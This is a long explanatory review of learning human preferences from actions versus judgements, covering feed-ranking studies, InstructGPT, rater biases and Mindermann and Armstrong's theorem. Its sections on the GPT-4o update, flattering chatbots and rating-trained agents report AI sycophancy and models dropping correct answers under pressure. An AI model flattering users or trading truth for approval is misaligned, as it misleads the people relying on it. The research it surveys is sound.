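That February, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it ("yes", "no" or "indifferent") and described the emotions in it and those it made them feel.

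Milli and colleagues used these answers to build a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The table shows how each of the other two feeds differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological feeds varied from user to user. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

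| Difference from the chronological feed | Ranked by engagement | Ranked by stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.266 | 0.095 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.119 | 0.439 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 0.236 | 0.045 |
| How much the reader wanted the tweets | 0.065 | 1.105 |
| How much the reader wanted the political tweets | −0.180 | 0.788 |

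People said they wanted the tweets in the engagement feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed. For political tweets, though, they preferred the chronological feed. The political tweets the algorithm picked were also much angrier.

The last two rows exaggerate how well a trained recommender could satisfy stated wishes. The researchers built the third feed from the same answers they then used to score it, whereas a real recommender has to predict what people would say about tweets they haven't rated. But the small pool of tweets limited how far the feeds could diverge. The engagement and chronological feeds had 2.35 tweets in common on average, so the researchers chose ten tweets from about 18.

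The stated-preference feed was less hostile mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but tweets attacking the opponents made up 33% of its political tweets, compared with 34% in the engagement feed. If people's liking for such attacks is a bias, it affects their answers as well as their clicks, and a policy fitted to either will include it.

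Milli and colleagues also tried subtracting half a point from every tweet that expressed political hostility. The answers were worth 1, 0 and −1, so the deduction could only change the order of tweets that the reader had rated equally. The share attacking opponents fell to 17%, and readers wanted the tweets they got just as much as before. Many tweets tie when there are only three possible answers, so one person's answers can be compatible with feeds that differ greatly in hostility, just as one person's demonstrations can be compatible with many reward functions.

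### Building a feed by hand

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found that young adults built feeds with about as much political variety as a feed ranked by engagement. Asking people what they want therefore doesn't always produce feeds that leave out the other side.

They began with a survey in which people had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. The same people then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more.

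The researchers deliberately left out people who showed no gap between their engagement and their coins. Only 4 of the 38 people they could have included fell into this group, but this is weak evidence that the gap is almost universal, because the definition of a gap was broad. It counted anyone who engaged with a low-quality post and gave that type of post at most one coin. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of the posts one coin each.

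In interviews, the 20 participants each chose one of three fictional users, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist, and built an ideal feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the posts by their engagement on Facebook. The hand-built feeds resembled the engagement-based feed less than random feeds did (p = 0.01), and they put more trustworthy sources near the top.

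The results may differ from the Twitter study's because Milli's participants said what they wanted to see themselves, while these participants decided what somebody else ought to see. People may care more about political balance in someone else's feed than in their own. The researchers had also chosen the 15 posts to cover both political sides, so a balanced feed was easy to build. The engagement ranking came from strangers' behaviour, so the interviews don't compare two policies learned from the same person.

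### When people reply to posts they dislike

The gap between engagement and stated wishes also depends on the type of engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values of 715 American X users with the posts in their feeds. In autumn 2024, the participants filled in a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from the "For You" feed, which X ranks. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

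The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Posts from the accounts that people followed agreed moderately with their stated values (0.302). But the values that made X more likely to promote a post tended to be the ones that people ranked lower (−0.150). Democrats' and Republicans' results differed:

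| Agreement with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values promoted by X's ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they sometimes replied to argue. Only 6.8% of the recorded engagements were replies, but X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to code the company published in 2023.

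Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and no chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking an infuriating political post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27, the photo scores 0.10 and the political post scores 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.155. The algorithm ranks the political post first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. If the user replies, the algorithm may predict more replies to similar posts and show more of those posts.

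This explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues didn't test whether replies cause the mismatch. Their data on individual behaviour contained 961 engagements by 149 people, and only about 65 of those engagements were replies. A second study by the same team again found that X's ranking conflicted with Democrats' values (−0.199), but it agreed slightly with Republicans' values (0.037). *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) similarly reports that the For You feed contained 80.3% more toxic content than the chronological feed for left-leaning users, with no significant difference for right-leaning ones.

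In the study by Epstein and colleagues, the posts that people liked and reposted agreed with their values. Stanford's article about the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, is therefore too broad in describing people as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. A recommender trained only on likes and reposts would probably match users' stated values better than one that gives replies a large weight, even though both learn from behaviour.

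Some of the same researchers measured how much a feed would change if it followed stated values instead of engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set the importance of each value with a slider and ranked the posts in their feeds accordingly. They compared this order with the engagement ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of posts in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected for unrelated rankings.

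This is one of the few direct measurements of how far two such policies differ, but a difference in what people want isn't the only possible explanation. A ranking by values ignores whether a post is about the reader's favourite football team or comes from a close friend, so it would differ from an engagement ranking even for someone who clicked only on posts they truly wanted to see.

### Quick choices and careful ones

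A person's behaviour can also be biased to different degrees depending on how quickly they decide. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied people's tendency to favour members of their own group. They predicted that an algorithm would learn more of this bias from quick, automatic choices than from deliberate ones. In their model, someone engages with a post with probability

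P(engage) = exp(u(1 − bg)) / (1 + exp(u(1 − bg)))

Here u is what the post is worth to the user, and g is 1 if the post comes from a member of another group and 0 otherwise. The number b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people decide quickly. This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between engaging with the post and scrolling past it, where scrolling past is worth 0.

Suppose a post from another group is worth 2 to the user and a post from their own group is worth 1.5. If b is 0.5 when the user scrolls quickly, they engage with the first post 73% of the time and the second 82% of the time. An algorithm that ranks by predicted engagement puts the less valuable post first. If b is 0.1 when the user thinks carefully, they engage with the first post 86% of the time, and the algorithm gets the order right.

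To test the prediction, Agan and colleagues had people choose between films recommended by strangers, whose names suggested whether they belonged to the participant's own group. People favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when randomly assigned to choose in a hurry. A recommender trained on the hurried choices was also more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

The team then examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from how people scroll through them, while People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from whom people choose to add. Users reported scrolling through posts more automatically than they looked through possible friends. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower than posts from friends of the user's own race, even when users said they wanted to see both equally. In India,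 the same happened between Hindus and Muslims. In neither country did the researchers detect this kind of bias in the friend suggestions.

One objection is that people may hide their prejudices when a researcher asks what they want to see. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same reluctance should also have affected their answers about possible friends. They accept that the two Facebook algorithms differ in other ways, so the film experiment is better evidence that speed is the cause.

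Clicking on a post and adding a friend are both actions, as are hurried and unhurried choices of films. The bias therefore varied among actions, much as people's snack choices changed with timing. An IRL algorithm might learn different reward functions from the same person depending on whether its data came from quick or slow decisions.

Asking people what they want can correct only the biases that disappear when they stop to think, so it doesn't remove every kind of favouritism. On Facebook, the engagement ranking favoured people's own race or religion more than their stated wishes did. But on Twitter, the stated-preference feed favoured people's own political side more than the engagement feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, while Agan's results suggest that racial and religious favouritism is more automatic.

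### Is a click like a demonstration?

Engagement ranking usually predicts clicks without inferring a reward function. In the simplest case, people follow the Boltzmann formula and decide only whether to engage with each post, so they are always more likely to engage with a more valuable post. Ranking posts by predicted engagement then gives the same order as ranking them by inferred reward. An IRL algorithm with the standard human model would make the same mistake about the post from another group.

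An advantage of IRL is that engineers can replace its model of the human with a better one. For example, a learner that allowed for angry replies could count them as evidence that the user didn't want to see the post. X's published weighting instead counts a likely reply in favor of showing the post.

A click also differs from a demonstration because the user isn't doing the algorithm's job. A driver who demonstrates driving controls the car, but someone who clicks on a post is reacting to a feed the platform put together. In that respect, clicks resemble raters' feedback in RLHF. Choosing whom to follow, or arranging posts by hand as Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia had people do, is closer to demonstrating how to build a feed.

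On X, posts from accounts people chose to follow matched their stated values fairly well. Those choices aren't fully independent evidence of what people value, though, since people often find new accounts through the ranked feed. The largest mismatches in these studies are between people's considered wishes and their immediate reactions, so similar mismatches may not occur when someone carefully demonstrates a task.

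Survey answers are an equally loose match for the judgements used in RLHF. The Twitter users rated tweets one at a time, and the values survey on X wasn't about posts. Christiano and colleagues' raters compared two samples of the machine's behaviour. The equivalent for a feed would be comparing two whole feeds, which might give different results from adding up ratings of single tweets. For example, someone might want to see each of ten tweets about an election, but not all ten in a row.

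Most recommenders also learn from many people at once, so other people's behaviour can make someone's feed conflict with their wishes even if their own clicks are unbiased. Agan and colleagues point out that if an algorithm predicts engagement from the average for similar posts, bias against some of another group's posts can lower the ranking of all of them. Epstein and colleagues' main analysis estimates which values X promotes across users' feeds, so a low match with one person's values doesn't show that X misread that person's own behaviour.

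Platforms also have their own aims. Most earn money from advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the engagement feed than on the chronological one. Other interests may also affect the ranking. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm amplified tweets by Elon Musk, the company's owner, far more than anyone else's. The news site Platformer had alleged that the company artificially boosted his tweets, which Musk denied. A feed shaped by such goals can differ from what people say they want even if their behaviour reveals their preferences perfectly.

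These results don't establish that stated wishes are a reliable record of what people want, since the wishes may be aspirational. Readers also gain little from a feed of worthy articles they don't open. Many platforms already combine survey answers with engagement data. In Khambatta's experiment, people who received the "ideal" article felt better off but enjoyed it less, and 60% of them would have preferred a random one.

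## Does the difference appear when language models are trained?

Developers train language models both on what people write and on how people judge the models' answers, and the two kinds of training produce models that behave differently. But the best-known example compares a model trained on demonstrations with the same model after further training, so it can't show that bias causes the difference.

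For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a trajectory is a whole answer. Writing an example answer is a demonstration, while ranking several answers or pressing a thumbs-up button is a judgement. Other evidence falls in between. A person who edits a draft is acting, but also shows that they prefer the new version to the old one. A person who continues or abandons a conversation is reacting to the model, like someone who clicks on a post.

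### Imitating written answers

The usual way to learn from written answers is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to make the tokens that people wrote more probable. This looks like plain copying, but Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is a special case of IRL. If the writers are Boltzmann-rational and don't discount, the fitted model π satisfies

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

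Here r is the writers' reward for adding token a to text s, s′ is the text with that token added, and V measures the reward still available from a given point. This is potential shaping with V as the potential, so the model's log-probabilities can serve as a reward function. Text also avoids one of the ambiguities of IRL because transitions within an answer are deterministic, with the next state always being the old text plus the new token.

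Imitation and IRL can still lead to different policies. Suppose writers give a short answer to a question 73% of the time and a long one 27% of the time. A model that imitates them does the same. With β = 1, these frequencies imply that the short answer has a reward 1 higher than the long one, so a model trained to maximise the inferred reward always gives the short answer.

Li and colleagues tested this extra step. They fine-tuned four open models on 100,000 example answers, calculated a reward for every token and then used reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up would penalise long answers. To avoid this, they used the difference in log-probability between the finished model and a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. In one arithmetic problem, this reward dropped at the digit where they had inserted a mistake. The models trained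 this way consistently beat those that were only fine-tuned on the example answers.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour without any new evidence from people, but it doesn't test human bias, because some of the example answers came from other language models. IRL can also help when each writer knows only part of a task, as in Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues' test with five arithmetic tools.

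### InstructGPT

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence from the same team of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the rankings and used it to train the fine-tuned model further, producing InstructGPT.

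Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest InstructGPT model gave true answers 71% of the time, compared with 52% for the demonstration-trained model. When the prompt instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, InstructGPT's answers were true 61% of the time and the demonstration-trained model's 85%. But the demonstration-trained model scored higher mostly by declining to answer. Only 21% of its replies were both true and informative, compared with 32% for InstructGPT.

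These differences don't show that the contractors wrote with one bias and ranked with another. InstructGPT started from the demonstration-trained model, so its training included all of that model's data, plus rankings on more prompts and a further round of optimisation. The contractors also judged which model was better, which favours the one trained on their judgements. Their judgements influenced the demonstration-trained model too, because the team used the reward model trained on their rankings to choose which fine-tuned version to keep.

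Optimisation can have a large effect by itself. Apart from a term that preserved general language skills, the further training maximised

E[ r(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here r(x, y) is the predicted reward of answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the demonstration-trained model. The second term penalises departures from π₀, with λ = 0.02. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one.

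If contractors prefer one of two answers only 52.5% of the time, the predicted reward for that answer is 0.1 higher. If π₀ gave both answers equally often, the best policy gives the preferred one e⁵ (about 148) times as often as the other. Training may stop well before this point, but it can still turn a slight preference into a large difference in behaviour, whether or not the preference is a bias.

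One of InstructGPT's flaws does look like the result of a bias in the contractors' judgements. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it produced a long answer claiming that nobody can predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that contractors favoured hedged answers because their instructions told them to reward answers that acknowledged the limits of a model's knowledge. Comparing the contractors' rankings with the answers they wrote would show whether they also hedged in their own writing.

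### What raters reward

Raters tend to favour longer answers. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100 in late 2023. Up to four models answered each person's opening prompt, which let the researchers compare answers to the same prompt. They also adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

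Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average. A similar increase in lists and headings raised the score by 1.9 points, and a similar increase in refusals or disclaimers lowered it by 2.1.

A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because the median answer had only 57 words and a longer one may have contained more of what the person needed. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, but the analysis has no independent check of whether they were. Earlier studies that Chen and colleagues cite are better evidence of bias, because people in them judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. In other studies, people preferred answers that agreed with them. InstructGPT's contractors apparently rewarded hedging rather than confidence, so instructions may change the direction of such a bias.

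Chen and colleagues also compared the ratings with participants' survey replies about seven attributes, including safety and creativity. They first measured the attributes from the text, for example by counting caution phrases to measure safety. On average, people who said they cared more about an attribute did not give significantly more weight to its text measure in their ratings (p = 0.30). But they gave higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute (p < 0.001). Much of the apparent gap between what people said and what they rewarded may therefore come from poor measures of the attributes.

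Chen and colleagues call ratings revealed preferences, which fits when ratings are compared with survey replies, because ratings look more like behaviour. But a rating looks more like a statement when compared with an answer that the person writes, and Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as following its contractors' "stated preferences". Martin pairs preference learning with stated preferences, which therefore makes sense only when the alternative is learning from what people do.

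A test on one person would also need more conversations than PRISM participants typically had, a median of six. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations randomly in half and used each half to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as length. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02, although other analyses found stable differences between people. Two reward models fitted to one person's ratings could therefore differ greatly just because each had too little data.

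### When the model flatters the rater

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, three days after completing its release. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

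OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release, looking at their ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The results seemed positive, so the company released it even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The episode isn't a clean test of judgements against actions, because OpenAI changed several parts of the training at once and its account doesn't separate the ratings from the patterns of use. If the ratings and the patterns of use both looked good, learning from early behaviour would not have prevented the problem.

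It may also matter whether the person rating an answer wrote the prompt. InstructGPT's contractors mostly ranked answers to other people's prompts, so a flattering answer didn't flatter them, whereas ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are often rating praise of themselves.

Controlled experiments support the view that people rate flattery highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality and reported a 13% higher likelihood of using the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was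 easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objective advice.

These answers still only covered what people said they would like to do. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also recorded what people did. They compared four versions of one language model, a default with no special instructions and three with different sets of instructions. In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy topics with one version and then rated it. In another, 198 people used a version to get feedback on emails they were writing. Naveed and Fain also tested how often each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

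| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version (five-point scale) | Exchanges per discussion | Discussions after which people changed their opinion rating | Improvement in emails (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | 3.57 | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | 3.38 | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.47 | 3.41 | 35.7% | 0.32 |
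| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.52 | 3.28 | 38.9% | 0.24 |

People were significantly less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any other, and found it less respectful. But they talked to it for about as long, changed their opinions about as often, and wrote final emails that were about as good. These measures of behaviour give little reason to penalise the accuracy-first version, but a reward model fitted to the ratings would penalise it.

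However, the researchers capped each discussion at seven exchanges and required email writers to ask for feedback at least twice, so people had limited room to behave differently. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, in which case its low ratings don't show that people wanted it to agree with them.

Longer experiments suggest that the timing of a judgement matters too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long study of chatbots that sought a personal relationship with the user. People first rated these chatbots 11 percentage points more engaging than ones that avoided a relationship, but the appeal faded. The paper concludes that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, overestimate long-term approval. *PRISM-X* (2026) raises a similar concern. Fine-tuning on people's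 preferences produced models that they consistently preferred in blind tests, but it also amplified flattery.

The appeal of flattery doesn't always fade, though. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who used a flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used a neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. Someone who rates each conversation separately could easily miss an effect like this.

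None of these experiments had the people who judged the answers also write the answers they would want a model to give. Someone who enjoys flattery might still write frank advice for others, so their judgements would favour flattery but their demonstrations would not. Or they might flatter others out of politeness, and then both methods would train a model that flatters.

### When judgements change over time

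People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons within two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time.

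On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when it involved more trade-offs. If someone departs at random 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same case will match only 68% of the time.

Random errors did not fully explain why people's answers changed. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed less in their predictions as the time between sessions grew. Some people considered fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions, while others seemed to change their answers more randomly. Prediction error was 5–16% higher for people whose answers and fitted models were unstable than for stable people.

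If someone demonstrates a task one week and compares recordings the next, a change of mind in between could be mistaken for a difference between how they act and how they judge. Researchers could check for this by collecting both kinds of evidence in every session. They would still have to decide whether the machine should follow the person's earlier or later preferences. A later answer may be better if the person has thought more about the problem, but not if they are just tired.

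### From single answers to long tasks

In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended after the model received a prompt, wrote one answer and got a score. This removes much of what could make the two channels diverge. A rater can read all of a short answer, and impatience matters less when there are no later steps to wait for. Two complete answers to the same prompt also have the same starting point and involve no luck, so the summed-reward and regret formulas predict the same choice between them.

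An agent that carries out a long task makes many decisions whose effects appear later. Suppose a software agent can run a slow test before it reports that it has finished. The wait lowers the user's reward by 1, but the test has a 40% chance of catching a bug that would later lower it by 5, so running the test raises expected reward by 1. With β = 1, a programmer who does the job alone and will have to deal with the bug runs the test 73% of the time. A rater who compares final reports and doesn't think about hidden bugs notices only the delay, and prefers the agent that skipped the test 73% of the time. An agent trained by IRL would then run the test, and one trained on the ratings would skip it.

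Small differences between policies also accumulate over many steps. If two agents choose differently at 1% of steps, a test of single steps will rarely reveal the difference. Over 100 steps, they will make at least one different choice in 63% of tasks, assuming the differences are independent. One different choice can lead the agents into different situations, where the demonstrations and comparisons may provide little evidence about what to do next.

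Delayed effects also occur in conversations. A clarifying question may look worse than an immediate answer but lead to a better result three messages later, and Laidlaw and colleagues expect RLHF to discourage such questions. Raters who see the whole conversation can account for the later benefit, but they have more to read and may overlook individual decisions. A comparison of agents trained on demonstrations and on judgements should therefore record the agents' intermediate actions as well as people's ratings of the final result.

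## Can the disagreement reveal what the person wants?

A disagreement between the two methods can help reveal what a person wants, but only if the learner also assumes something about how people act or judge. Without such an assumption, the learner can tell that the two kinds of evidence conflict but not which one to believe.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a person who says they want avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from statements will confidently infer that they prefer toast, while one that learns from behaviour will confidently infer that they prefer cake. This disagreement doesn't reveal whether the person wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation, or only says "toast" to impress their friends, because they would say and eat the same things in both cases.

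Neither a person's actions nor their judgments are right by default. The office workers in Amsterdam who chose fruit for the following week, then switched to chocolate when the day came, may have acted against their own interests. Poor judgment may also explain why people preferred a flattering chatbot to an accurate one, although it helped them no more with their emails.

### One behaviour, many explanations

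More evidence alone would not remove the difficulty. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's biases. A learner observes only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

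Suppose a driver stops for a burger every evening. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for stopping | Reward for going home | What the driver wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 1 | 0 | The burger |
| Picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | To go home |
| Counts later rewards at half, then picks the best | 0.6 | 1 | To go home |
| Stops whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Neither |

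There are many more between these. Every possible reward function fits the driver's behaviour when paired with the planner in the last row, because that planner ignores the reward function. This is enough to prove the first part of the theorem.

The learner can't guarantee a small loss either. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the wrong choice at the restaurant can lower the driver's reward by as much as 2. A car that decides by coin toss every evening still loses 1 on average in the worst case. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general result that, for any policy, some reward function makes the machine's regret at least half the largest possible regret.

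Watching the driver for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every state. IRL's more familiar ambiguities, by contrast, can shrink when the learner sees the person in new environments.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't pick out the true one.

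For any pair that fits, running its planner on its reward function gives the person's policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into the pair in the last row of the table. That empty explanation is therefore hardly any longer than the simplest explanation that fits.

The same trick works if the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before making a plan. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but a machine that maximised the reversed rewards would do the worst thing it could for the driver. Both steps assume a programming language that can express such simple operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

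Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify the exact strength of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. One possible reply is that people's behaviour is itself complicated, so a program containing their real preferences and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. That would weaken the conjecture, but it wouldn't help a learner tell a reward function from its opposite.

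### What the theorem leaves open

Despite the theorem, a machine may still be able to learn what people want. People regularly work out each other's preferences and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. No observation can supply them. The Boltzmann formula is one such assumption. It rules out the driver who always picks the worst option, but also the impatient driver.

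The theorem also doesn't limit how well a machine can predict people. A learner could predict every stop at the restaurant without knowing whether the driver was glad to have stopped. But to act for the driver, it needs to know which parts of the behaviour to help with and which to correct.

Armstrong later wrote that readers tended to misunderstand the result, either dismissing it as irrelevant or taking it to mean that nobody can know anything. In practice, it means that researchers have to put in some assumptions by hand, and how many is still an open question.

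The theorem also applies to comparisons, because choosing the better of two clips is behaviour too. A planner that covers both driving and choosing clips can still fit any reward function. Armstrong makes the same point about everything people have ever written. A learner could treat all of it as written for effect, like a dishonest politician's speech, and still model everyone as acting perfectly.

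### Using two channels to find the bias

Sammy Martin's comment, which raised the question about CIRL and human preferences, proposed a way to make fewer assumptions. Martin argued that many biases differ between acting and approving, while preferences and beliefs stay the same, so a learner can attribute whatever changes between the two to bias.

The earlier formula for a choice between two options shows how far this gets. If the better option's true advantage is Δ, the learner infers Δ + b_act from actions and Δ + b_judge from judgements. Subtracting one from the other gives

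b_act − b_judge

The preference has dropped out, so the gap contains only bias. But the learner has to estimate Δ, and it has only two measurements for three unknowns, Δ and the two biases. In the restaurant example, the advantage of going home came out as −1 from the driver's actions and 4 from their judgements. The true advantage could be 4, with the actions biased by −5, or −1, with the judgements biased by 5, or 2, with both biased. A third channel would add one more measurement but also one more unknown bias.

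Martin expected the learner to need some examples labelled as biases, only fewer than it would with one channel. The restaurant shows how a single assumption can be enough. Let B be the value of the burger, D the value of dinner, and w the weight the driver gives to anything in the future. Suppose the learner assumes that impatience affects choices about the future but not comparisons of finished evenings. It then has three measurements:

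- At the wheel in the evening: B − wD = 1
- Choosing a route in the morning: w(D − B) = 2
- Comparing recordings at the weekend: D − B = 4

The second and third give w = 0.5, and the first then gives B = 6 and D = 10, which are the true values. Without the weekend comparisons, the learner couldn't have found these values, because a burger worth 15, a dinner worth 17.5 and a weight of 0.8 fit the evening and morning choices just as well. In this case, the learner can identify the bias because the channels conflict.

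The calculation also needs a correct estimate of the random error in each channel. If the driver chooses more carelessly in the morning than at the weekend, with β = 0.5 instead of 1, the morning preference will look half as strong even if the driver is not impatient.

### When both channels share a bias

When the driver was equally impatient in both channels, both gave −1, so the learner had no disagreement to explain. More generally, any part of a bias that both channels share ends up in the inferred preference.

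False beliefs are a likely example. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 211 people gave feedback on movement through a grid. The researchers first gave participants an understanding of how the grid world worked, then changed it with written instructions. These beliefs influenced people's feedback whether they compared pairs of trajectories, corrected a trajectory or switched the robot off.

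None of these three is a demonstration, but a false belief should affect demonstrations too. A driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed will take the long way, and will also prefer a recording of a car that takes the long way. Martin's proposal already treats beliefs as constant across the channels, so the learner would need another way to separate beliefs from preferences. That is easy in this example, because the learner can check whether the bridge is open.

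### When the preference itself changes

The opposite problem arises when what a person wants depends on their role. The unbiased person described earlier values a fast bend at 2 as a driver and −1 as a passenger. A learner that attributes the whole gap to bias will estimate one true value and apply it to both roles. If that estimate is the average, 0.5, its car will take bends too fast for its passenger.

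Time can have the same effect as role. The driver in the restaurant example might be hungrier in the evening rather than impatient, so that a burger really is worth more to them then. If the burger gains 5 in value at the wheel and 2 when they choose the morning route, this explanation matches all three measurements exactly without any bias. The learner needs more evidence to tell the two explanations apart, which it could get by asking the driver to compare recordings while hungry.

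Martin accepted a version of this limit, and thought the proposal should help unless preferences and beliefs change more between acting and approving than biases do. An experimenter could test this for driving by having people judge the same drive from the driver's seat and from the passenger's. If most of the gap between actions and judgements disappeared when people judged from the driver's seat, most of it would have come from the change of role.

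The person may also have no settled preference. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* cites sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion on, or constructed their preferences on the spot from cues in the situation. It argues that this happens most with value-laden judgements, which matter most for alignment. Comparing two improvised answers doesn't reveal a stable preference.

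### How many examples would be enough?

Whether a few labelled examples would be enough depends on how human minds work, and Armstrong describes two possibilities. In the optimistic one, people label some clear cases, such as an instance of someone being swayed by an irrelevant number, and the algorithm generalises from these to what people mean by a bias, a belief and a preference. It can then use psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels to refine these rough concepts.

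In the pessimistic scenario, the three categories don't have clean boundaries. Paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number is a bias, and paying more for better-tasting chocolate is a preference, but the two are formally very similar because in both, something about the situation changes what the person will pay. Racial bias and hindsight bias look quite different from either of these, and from each other. An algorithm that learned from a few examples would therefore go wrong on cases unlike the ones people had labelled. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, just as a perfect image classifier would still fail if its training labels were wrong or too few to settle the unclear cases.

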